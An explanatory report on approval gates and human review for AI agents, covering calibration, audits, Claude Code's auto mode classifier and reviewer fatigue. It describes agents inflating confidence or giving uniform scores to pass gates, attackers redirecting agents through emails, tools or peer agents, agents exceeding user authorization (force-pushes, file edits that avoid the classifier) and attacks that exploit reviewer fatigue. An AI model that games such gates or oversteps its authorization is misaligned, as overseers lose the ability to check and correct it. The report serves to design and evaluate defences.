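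A small sample can reveal shared errors. If the company holds each batch until a reviewer has checked one action from it, ten reviews a day would cost $40 and prevent an expected loss of $4,000. Review is harder to justify if a shared fault makes only a tenth of a batch wrong. The company would then need 29 checks per batch for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Those checks would cost $1,160 a day, while the expected loss would be only $400 a day. They would pay for themselves only if a hundred wrong refunds on one day do much more harm than a hundred spread over several months.

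## Agents and attackers that exploit the rule

Nobody stood to gain from the errors described so far. But an agent can gain from an error if its training rewards it for getting actions approved, and so can an outsider who profits by redirecting a payment.

### When approval pays

Hathidara's agent earned the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of success. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for getting past the gate. In its model, an agent states confidence r in an action whose true chance of success is p. The agent loses w_C(r − p)² for inaccuracy and gains w_A·R if the action passes the gate, where R is the value of the task, w_C is the weight on accuracy and w_A is the weight on acting without review.

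If p is below the threshold, a truthful report costs nothing but also earns nothing. The cheapest report that passes is the threshold itself. With r set to the threshold, the agent therefore does better by inflating its confidence when

w_A·R > w_C(r − p)²

Suppose w_C = 1, w_A·R = 0.04 and the threshold is 0.95. If an action has p = 0.80, an agent that claims 95% loses (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225 and gains 0.04, so it inflates its confidence. If p = 0.70, the loss would be 0.0625, so the agent reports 70% and accepts a review. The loss equals the gain at p = 0.75.

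Because the penalty is squared, exaggerating confidence slightly adds almost nothing to it. Suppose an agent meets the company's 99% threshold by claiming 99% confidence in a refund that has a 98% chance of being right. The exaggeration raises its expected penalty by 0.0001, whereas the penalty for complete confidence in a wrong action is 1.

A company that knows its agent's incentives can allow for them by setting a higher threshold. The 95% threshold in this example approves exactly the actions with at least a 75% chance of success, so it would suit a company that wanted a 75% cut-off. The company has to set the threshold √(w_A·R/w_C) above the cut-off it wants, which is 20 points here. Because the threshold can't exceed 100%, with w_C = 1 the company can enforce a true 95% cut-off only if approval is worth at most 0.0025 to the agent, and a 99% cut-off only if it is worth at most 0.0001.

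Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either, because actions with true chances of 80% and 94% both score exactly 95% here, and no cut-off can separate them. Conformal calibration could correct the scores if they were all three points too high.

The trilemma in the title concerns three goals: always choosing the most useful action, always reporting accurate confidence, and always acting without approval. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can fully achieve all three if some of the most useful actions fall below the threshold. An agent can report its confidence accurately and ask for approval when it is unsure, inflate its reported confidence, or choose a less useful action that it is sure of. For example, the company's agent might send a holding email, for which it can accurately report high confidence, instead of the refund a customer is owed.

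The model assumes that the agent knows p exactly, that the company doesn't, and that each decision stands alone. A language model may never calculate any of this, but the argument is that training favors whatever reports earn more reward. This argument has a gap when the threshold is sharp. Reporting slightly more than the truth then earns nothing extra, so training that only makes small adjustments may leave the reports accurate. If the reports vary enough to cross the threshold by chance, training can reinforce the ones that do. For one broad class of random variation, Lovén and colleagues prove that training pushes accurate reports upward however small the reward for approval is.

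### An experiment with selected answers

The researchers tested the theory by selecting among a model's answers instead of training the model. Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, up to 32 times each, and the researchers used an average of its token probabilities as its confidence. A program then picked the answer with the highest payoff, using the correct answer to score accuracy. They varied the number of answers, the reward for approval and the threshold across 540 configurations.

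Choosing among 32 answers halved the squared error of the confidence scores when there was no reward for approval. With the largest reward, that error was 41% higher than with no reward. The chosen scores also bunched just above the threshold. When the threshold was 70%, 66% of the chosen answers to questions that the model got right less than 70% of the time had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% without selection. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

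The method partly determined the direction of this result, because the program selected answers by a formula that included the reward for approval. The experiment still shows that ordinary variation among a model's answers allows substantial inflation, but Lovén and colleagues leave to future work whether an agent would learn to inflate during training.

### One score for every action

An agent can also get risky actions approved while its scores remain calibrated. Suppose 9,000 of the company's daily actions have a 99.5% chance of being right and 1,000 have an 80% chance. If the agent scores each action by its own chance of being right, a gate with a 95% threshold executes only the 9,000 safer actions, and the company should expect 45 errors a day. If the agent instead gives every action the average success rate, 97.55%, the gate executes all 10,000, and the company should expect 245.

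Like the constant score in the opening section, these scores are calibrated over the fleet but give the gate no information about which actions to escalate. Lovén and colleagues point out that the usual calibration checks, which group cases by score, would miss this problem. To detect it, the company has to compare success rates across kinds of action, such as refunds and account closures.

An agent that gives every action the same score, equal to its average, avoids review only if that average clears the threshold. If the threshold were 99% and the average were lower, every action would go to a reviewer.

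### What many outcomes reveal

A single outcome can't expose inflation, because an action with an 80% chance of success usually succeeds. Many outcomes can. Suppose an agent claims 95% and its true rate is 80%, a gap of 0.15. The company draws a line halfway between them, at 87.5%, and concludes that the agent is inflating if its observed success rate falls below the line. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a wrong conclusion after K independent outcomes is at most e^(−K × gap²/2). Keeping that chance to 5% requires

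K ≥ 2 ln(1/0.05)/gap² = 5.99/0.0225 ≈ 266.3

so about 270 outcomes are enough. The formula is cautious. An exact binomial calculation shows that 50 are enough for this gap if the company treats six or more failures as a sign of inflation. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect, because the number grows with the inverse square of the gap. For a claim of 99% and a true rate of 98%, the formula gives about 60,000 outcomes, and even the exact calculation needs well over a thousand.

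To save effort, the company's auditors should first check actions that scored just above the cut-off, because an agent that inflates its scores only as much as it needs to will land there. Fifty of these checks cost $200. If the company instead spread 50 checks over all executed actions, they might include only a few inflated scores.

Audits also have to sample actions that would otherwise have run without review. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) builds random checks into the gate. The system estimates how likely help is to improve the agent's output. It always requests help when that estimate is above a cut-off, and otherwise requests it with a small fixed probability. It then adjusts the cut-off based on whether the help made a difference. If it checks 5% of the cases below the cut-off, each one where help made a difference counts 20 times,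 to represent the cases it didn't check.

The method is meant to limit how often the agent goes ahead alone when help would have mattered. It requires no assumption about how those cases arise. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, the agent asked for help much less often with the method than when it decided for itself, and its rate of failing to ask when help would have mattered was similar or lower.

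It helps the company that no report, however confident, can lower an action's chance of review below the fixed minimum. With a 5% minimum, the company would review 400 of the 8,000 actions that its gate executes each day, at a cost of $1,600 a day. The limit still applies to an average over many actions, and the company learns from a check only if the reviewer is right.

### Separating the score from the reward

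Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to have an actor choose actions and a separate critic supply the confidence score, with the critic rewarded only for accuracy. The critic gains nothing from approval, so it has no incentive to inflate the score. But it needs as much information about the action as the actor has. A typical error of two percentage points lowers the critic's accuracy score by only about 0.0004, yet is enough to move a refund with a 98% chance of being correct past a 99% threshold.

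The other remedy is for the company to commit in advance to which actions the agent may take alone. The agent hands over everything else, along with any permitted action whose true chance of success is below the threshold. This depends on the recipient doing the work well and on a mechanism that blocks any departure from the agreed rule. The model doesn't include a way to build that mechanism, and without it the agent still gains by exaggerating.

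The company can use a separate critic and stop rewarding its agents for avoiding review. Adding the critic is probably the easier change. Neither change helps if the training data already favors confident answers for some other reason.

### Attackers who choose the cases

Agents read web pages, emails and documents that outsiders may have written, and some contain text meant to redirect the agent. A guarantee based on ordinary cases doesn't cover such text. Conformal risk control relies on the next action being equally likely to be any of the 1,000 in the shuffled set, which isn't true when an attacker chooses the action.

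Suppose the gate always approves one unusual kind of fraudulent request, which makes up 0.1% of ordinary traffic. These requests add 0.1 percentage points to the joint error rate, well within a 1% cap. If an attacker discovers this and sends only such requests, the gate is wrong about all of them. A larger calibration sample would measure the 0.1% more precisely, but the gate would still approve every one of these requests. A calibrated confidence score has the same weakness, since a score of 99% is the average accuracy across all the ordinary actions that receive it.

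Errors count against an error budget once somebody finds them, but they all count equally, so an attacker can choose the most harmful ones. The company's 280 allowed errors would cost $1,400 if they were all mistaken $5 refunds. If an attacker caused half of them and diverted $5,000 each time, they would cost about $700,000, and the count would still be 280. A budget for total harm would stop the agents sooner, though the most damaging actions would still need mandatory review.

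### Harm divided among many actions

An attacker may also cause harm through actions that each look acceptable alone. With the leaked certificate in the opening section, the harm appears only when someone reads several steps together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates such cases from those where a single message reveals the harm. It counts a warning as successful only if the warning comes after the harm has become recognizable and no later than the harmful step, so raising the alarm at the start of every run does not improve a monitor's score.

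A per-action gate can miss this kind of harm even when every score is reasonable. If the gate allows any action with a risk score of up to 0.15, a run of five actions that each score 0.10 will pass. Opoku and Banahene's formula gives that run a score of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, which a limit on whole runs could catch. But if each step scores zero, so does the run, however harmful the combination is. Lin and colleagues likewise warn that better calibration of individual steps doesn't guarantee calibration for the whole run.

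A better approach is to judge the run as a whole. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied guard models, which screen text for harm. On pairs of runs that differed only in the definition of the tool the agent called, the guards' verdicts were no better than chance, even though their internal activations contained enough information to tell safe runs from harmful ones. The researchers then trained a simple probe to read those activations. Across six benchmarks, the probe's average macro-F1, a measure that balances missed harm against false alarms, was 80.7 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best open guard model. More elaborate probes reached 86.2.

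*Trust No Tool* (2026), which deals with tools that return malicious results, also found useful signals in a run's history when the final action looked harmless. For example, an unusually smooth run can be suspicious, because a malicious tool may suppress the variation and warnings that normal runs produce. Checking a single run's history doesn't help if the pieces of a harmful task are in separate runs. The company would then have to compare runs across its fleet.

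### Guarantees against small changes

Robust conformal prediction extends the usual guarantee to inputs that an attacker has slightly altered. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), Gendler and colleagues began this line of work in 2021 by combining conformal prediction with randomized smoothing. Smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and records how often the model gives each answer. Because the noisy versions of two similar inputs overlap, a small change to the input can shift those frequencies by only a limited amount.

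For images with normally distributed noise of size σ, a change of size d can lower an answer's frequency f to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(f) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an answer wins 90% of the time and the change is half the size of the noise, it still wins at least 78% of the time.

Running a model thousands of times per input takes a lot of compute. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces 1,950 of those runs with one and uses conformal risk control to limit the resulting mistakes, which are approvals of inputs whose answer the attacker has changed. The same formula gives the stricter cap needed during calibration. To keep the mistake rate below 5% when the attacker's change is half the size of the noise, the simplest version of the method calibrates on ordinary inputs with a cap of about 1.6%.

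The guarantee held in their test on news articles, but it covered few articles once the attacker could add more than a word or two. These are the shares of articles whose topic label each method could certify:

| Tokens inserted | Full smoothing | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

Five tokens are only a few words, but an attacker who emails the company's agent controls the whole email. Zargarbashi and colleagues also assume that the unaltered inputs come from the same population as the calibration data, and that the attacker doesn't control that population. Their limit is an average over all inputs.

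The random noise also has to be unpredictable. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains that its guarantee holds on average over the noise, and that an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed. Other methods have the same restriction on the size of the change. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) calibrate on attacked data, which kept coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead calculates how far an ordinary guarantee could fall for each size of change. A company could use this to decide whether the ordinary guarantee is good enough, but only if it knows how much an attacker can alter.

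### Separate thresholds under adaptive attack

Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of field, such as recipients or credentials, and these thresholds don't depend on the size of the change. They tested them against an attacker who picks the least detectable of several successful attacks, all from families absent from the calibration data. Target fields decide where a message or payment goes. With a 2% limit, a single fixed threshold let through violations in 3.6% to 6.5% of these fields, while the separate thresholds let through none.

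Most of that protection seems to come from separating the fields. In eight other tests that applied the thresholds to new models and attacks without recalibration, fixed thresholds for each role also stayed within the limit every time. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds to the new conditions, conformal calibration raised the share of tests within the limit from 89.4% to 97.5%.

The thresholds still depend on the detector. In a harder test, the detector could no longer recognize attacks by matching the attacker's wording, and its AUROC for target fields fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than chance. A single threshold from the earlier conditions then allowed violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating for each role reduced the average to 0.04%, but the gate changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields. A detector better suited to disguised text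 lowered the share of harmless fields affected to 64%.

Recalibration also requires labelled examples of the new attack, which the company may not have until after the attack succeeds. The guarantee covers only the values in the fields, so an attacker could still influence which tool the agent calls, the order of its calls or what it leaves out.

### Agents that follow one another

Misleading text can also come from other agents. The debate system that Wang, Xie and colleagues built acts when only one answer remains above a calibrated cut-off and otherwise asks a person. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested this kind of rule on models that answered alone during calibration but later saw other agents agree on a wrong answer.

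The experiment tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Coverage, the share of questions for which the right answer stays above the cut-off, fell from 90% to 74%, but only when the other agents all agreed on a wrong answer. When the other agents disagreed, coverage rose to about 94%.

Overall coverage for the four models combined was 76%, but on the least confident tenth of the questions to which the guarantee still applied, it fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker who influenced only a tenth of all questions could lower coverage on those questions by about 40 points and still leave overall coverage at 86%. A company that monitored only overall coverage might mistake that for ordinary variation.

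When the other agents turned a right answer into a wrong one, the four models combined also acted on the wrong answer without asking a person 12% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model tested separately, did so 71% of the time, even though it was the most confident of the models before it saw the other agents' answers.

The usual repairs didn't work. Giving more weight to similar past questions changed nothing, because the questions were the same and only the model's scores had changed. Setting a separate cut-off for each model left three of the four models below the 90% coverage target. Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored coverage to 90%, but the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% in normal conditions. This calibration also requires the company to know which conditions the attacker will create.

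A company can choose a model that is harder to sway. Hu and Su found that the share of answers a model changes to match its peers predicted well how much coverage it would lose, while its confidence when answering alone did not. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on about 76% of questions and Gemma-2-9B on about 16%, although they were almost equally confident beforehand. With its own cut-off, Gemma kept its overall coverage at 90%, but coverage on its least confident questions fell to 71%. Where other agents' messages can reach the model, the researchers recommend that it not act without review just because a single answer remains. The company could also have each agent commit to an answer before it reads the others', and base the gate on the scores from that stage. Those scores would match the conditions of calibration, but they would not reflect anything the agents might have learned from each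 other.

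## Human reviewers and a gate in wide use: Claude Code's auto mode

Escalating an action prevents an error only if the reviewer notices that the action is wrong. Some of the best evidence on how often reviewers notice comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. It used to ask the user to approve most such actions. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for individual and team plans in August. According to the product's documentation, *Permission modes*, interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

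### How the gate works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Actions that only read information run immediately. Edits to files in the project folder also run immediately, because the developer can review them later in version history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier before they run.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning, which could talk it into a bad decision, or the output of the agent's tools, which could expose it directly to an attacker's text on a web page. As a result, the classifier lacks some facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't check whose job that is.

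Auto mode uses two stages to decide whether to block an action. The first gives only a yes or no and is instructed to lean toward blocking. If the answer is to block, the second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

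The gate therefore combines a test of each action with a small limit on blocked actions per session. The limit works like an error budget, except that it counts blocks instead of errors. Harmful actions that the classifier allows do not count toward it, and an agent with an unusual but permitted task may reach it without making an error. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

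The count is more useful against an agent that keeps trying harmful actions, though it may stop the agent too late. If the classifier has an independent 83% chance of catching each harmful action, an agent that proposes only harmful actions has a 43% chance of getting at least one through before three blocks in a row. With no user to fall back on, Claude Code originally ended unattended runs at the limit, but the current documentation says that the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

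### Seventeen percent of 52 actions

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones (false alarms). It also let through 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions (misses), in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized in order to finish a task. The first stage alone had 8.5% false alarms and 6.6% misses, so adding the second stage reduced false alarms but increased misses.

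Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterward, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems, but that statement doesn't address how careful human review usually is.

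### What people catch

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for routine commands, so that figure alone doesn't show approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading approval requests as they pile up. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that they refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous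 commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points, but the study's design leaves more room for doubt. Anthropic ran the study and sells the product. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike many of the overeager actions that the classifier misses. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

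Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Manual sessions could therefore contain more harm even if manual review worked just as well as auto mode.

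*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which people did much better. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Approval varied widely by action, with 21% approving a public post saying that the user was traveling and 88% approving a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions exceeded the task, so participants had more reason to stay alert than Anthropic's testers did. Some participants may also have approved such actions because they welcomed the extra help.

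A second group in Yan's experiment saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. Shortening the list from 18 prompts to ten didn't make participants noticeably stricter.

User review can fail because the approval prompt doesn't make an action's effect clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, users had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

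Users who approve fewer actions individually may still be paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of the agent's steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to replace some approval with watching the agent, which works for mistakes they can undo.

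The same evidence raises a question about auto mode's fallback, which passes the decision to a person after repeated blocks. In Anthropic's study, people approved 85% of the commands that the classifier had blocked. They may look more carefully at a prompt that follows three blocks than at a routine one, but the study didn't test that.

### An independent test with 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old branches of code, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A typical request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belong to other people. An answer key lists which items the agent may touch.

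The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the permitted set. Auto mode let through 115 of those, a miss rate of 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 87%.

| Actions | Out of bounds | Let through | Miss rate | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits it didn't check | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
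| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The second tier let the file edits through. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored files, which had the same effect. Auto mode still exempts most edits in the working folder, according to its current documentation. The company would have the same gap if its gate checked refund commands but let agents edit the spreadsheet that the payment system reads.

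Anthropic's 17% and this 81% aren't directly comparable, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, and in each one someone had noticed that the agent went too far. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that left the limits unclear and put permitted and forbidden items side by side. Their 81% also includes edits that never reached the classifier.

Both figures are miss rates, meaning the share of wrong actions that get through. An error budget limits the joint error rate, which is the miss rate multiplied by the share of proposals that are wrong. On AmPermBench, 56% of the actions were out of bounds, so the 81% miss rate gives a joint error rate of 45%. If only one action in 1,000 were out of bounds, the same miss rate would give a joint error rate of 0.08%.

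A retest suggests that many of the misses happened because instructions were missing. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on newer versions of three products. Claude Code missed 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions (54%), Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 28 of 35 (80%) and OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84 (93%). Claude Code's figure is rough, since its classifier missed 10 and then 16 of the same 24 actions when the researchers reran it.

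Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output, such as a rule that the agent may delete only the user's own files. This doesn't fit Ji and colleagues' description of their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, the agents proposed no out-of-bounds actions.

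The researchers took those rules from the answer key, so they were complete, which a user's own instructions rarely are. Still, the company might gain more by writing down which refunds its agents may issue than by buying a better classifier. A stronger model didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 cut Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to answer any second-stage request, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

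If a rule must hold every time, the company shouldn't leave it to the classifier. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code shortens a long transcript, it may lose a limit the user stated in conversation, and recommends a fixed rule that denies the action in every mode. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, goes further and advises that ordinary software, not a language model, should make the final decision about which actions need approval.

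### A threshold for reviewers who miss errors

The original cost formula for a per-action threshold assumed that review catches every error. Suppose it catches only a share h. Executing an action with error probability e still has an expected cost of e × c_w, but escalating it now costs c_l for the review plus (1 − h) × e × c_w for errors that the reviewer approves. Escalation is therefore cheaper only when

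e > c_l/(h × c_w)

If a review costs $4, an error costs $400, and reviewers catch every error, the cut-off for review is a 1% chance of error. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the cut-off rises to 4/(0.136 × 400), or about 7%, and the confidence threshold falls from 99% to about 93%. Anthropic's study did not calculate these thresholds, which rest on the example company's invented costs. Reviewers who check refunds may also catch a larger or smaller share of errors than testers who check commands.

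| Errors that review catches | Escalate above this chance of error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants) | 1.7% |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers, early in a session) | 5.9% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers, overall) | 7.4% |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts) | 20% |

For a refund with a 98% chance of being right, a $4 review that catches 13.6% of errors saves only $1.09 on average, instead of the $8 it would save if it caught them all. The higher cut-off means that the company is paying for reviews that prevent little, not that the refund is any safer. The company should improve the reviews or find another kind of check.

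Mandatory review of rare, severe actions has the same weakness. If wrongly closing an account costs $20,000, the cut-off is still only about 0.15%, so the company should keep reviewing closures. But reviewers who caught 13.6% of errors would approve 86% of wrong closures. Adding a second reviewer would raise the share caught to only 25%, even if the two reviewers' misses were independent. For these actions, the company needs a slower and better-informed review, or a delay during which it can reverse the closure.

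A cheap automatic check is worth using much more widely than human review. Suppose a classifier costs one cent per action, catches 89% of errors and raises a false alarm on 0.4% of actions, each of which leads to a $4 review. The total is about 2.6 cents per action, so the check saves money whenever the chance of a $400 error is above about 0.007%. This is why it makes sense for auto mode to check nearly every shell command. A wrong refund may look exactly like a right one, though, so the company can't assume that a classifier would catch 89% of its errors.

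### When more review lets more errors through

In the formula, h is fixed, but it probably falls as the gate escalates more actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 hand-labelled agent actions and a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, their chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

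| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | If the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every simulated case, escalating all actions let through more dangerous ones than escalating about two-thirds. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse as they saw more prompts, but they caught only about 17% even at the start, so their curve was very different from the simulated one. The testers who got past 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of their lower rate.

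An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When there are 50 harmless actions and the gate escalates 88% of them, the reviewer approves the malicious action 40% of the time. When the gate escalates 26%, the attack does not succeed until the attacker sends about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects real attacks of this kind, along with harmless-looking summaries that encourage reviewers to approve.

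Fatigue matters for an error budget because teams usually respond to an exhausted budget by escalating more actions. Suppose 300 of the company's 10,000 daily proposals are wrong, and the gate escalates 2,000 proposals, including 250 of the wrong ones. The other 50 run without review, for a joint error rate of 0.5%. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, they approve the remaining 100, so 150 errors a day take effect.

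Suppose the error budget then runs out, and the company sends all 10,000 actions to review. The joint error rate falls to zero because the gate executes nothing without review. But if the extra load means reviewers catch only 40% of the wrong actions, they approve 180 of them, more than took effect before. Sending everything to review helps only if reviewers still catch more than half of the wrong actions. The budget should therefore include wrong actions that reviewers approve, because a company that counts only the errors its gate executes would think the problem had gone away.

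The company's four reviewers already handle 500 actions each per day, ten times the number at which Anthropic's testers were catching about 5%. To limit each reviewer to 50 a day, the company would need 40 people. Each would spend about 50 minutes a day on reviews, so the company could share the queue among staff who have other jobs. It is uncertain whether this would restore their attention, because Anthropic counted prompts within a single session and didn't test the effect of breaks.

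AWS recommends watching for reviewer fatigue and adjusting the thresholds in response. It also advises giving reviewers the data behind a proposal and its likely consequences, because review becomes a formality when they see only the proposed action. The company can measure h directly by borrowing Anthropic's method and planting in the queue wrong proposals that the system will never execute. With 100 planted errors, which cost $400 to review, the measured h would usually be within ten percentage points of the true value. Planting some early in a shift and some late would show how many reviews a person can do before another is no longer worth its $4 cost.
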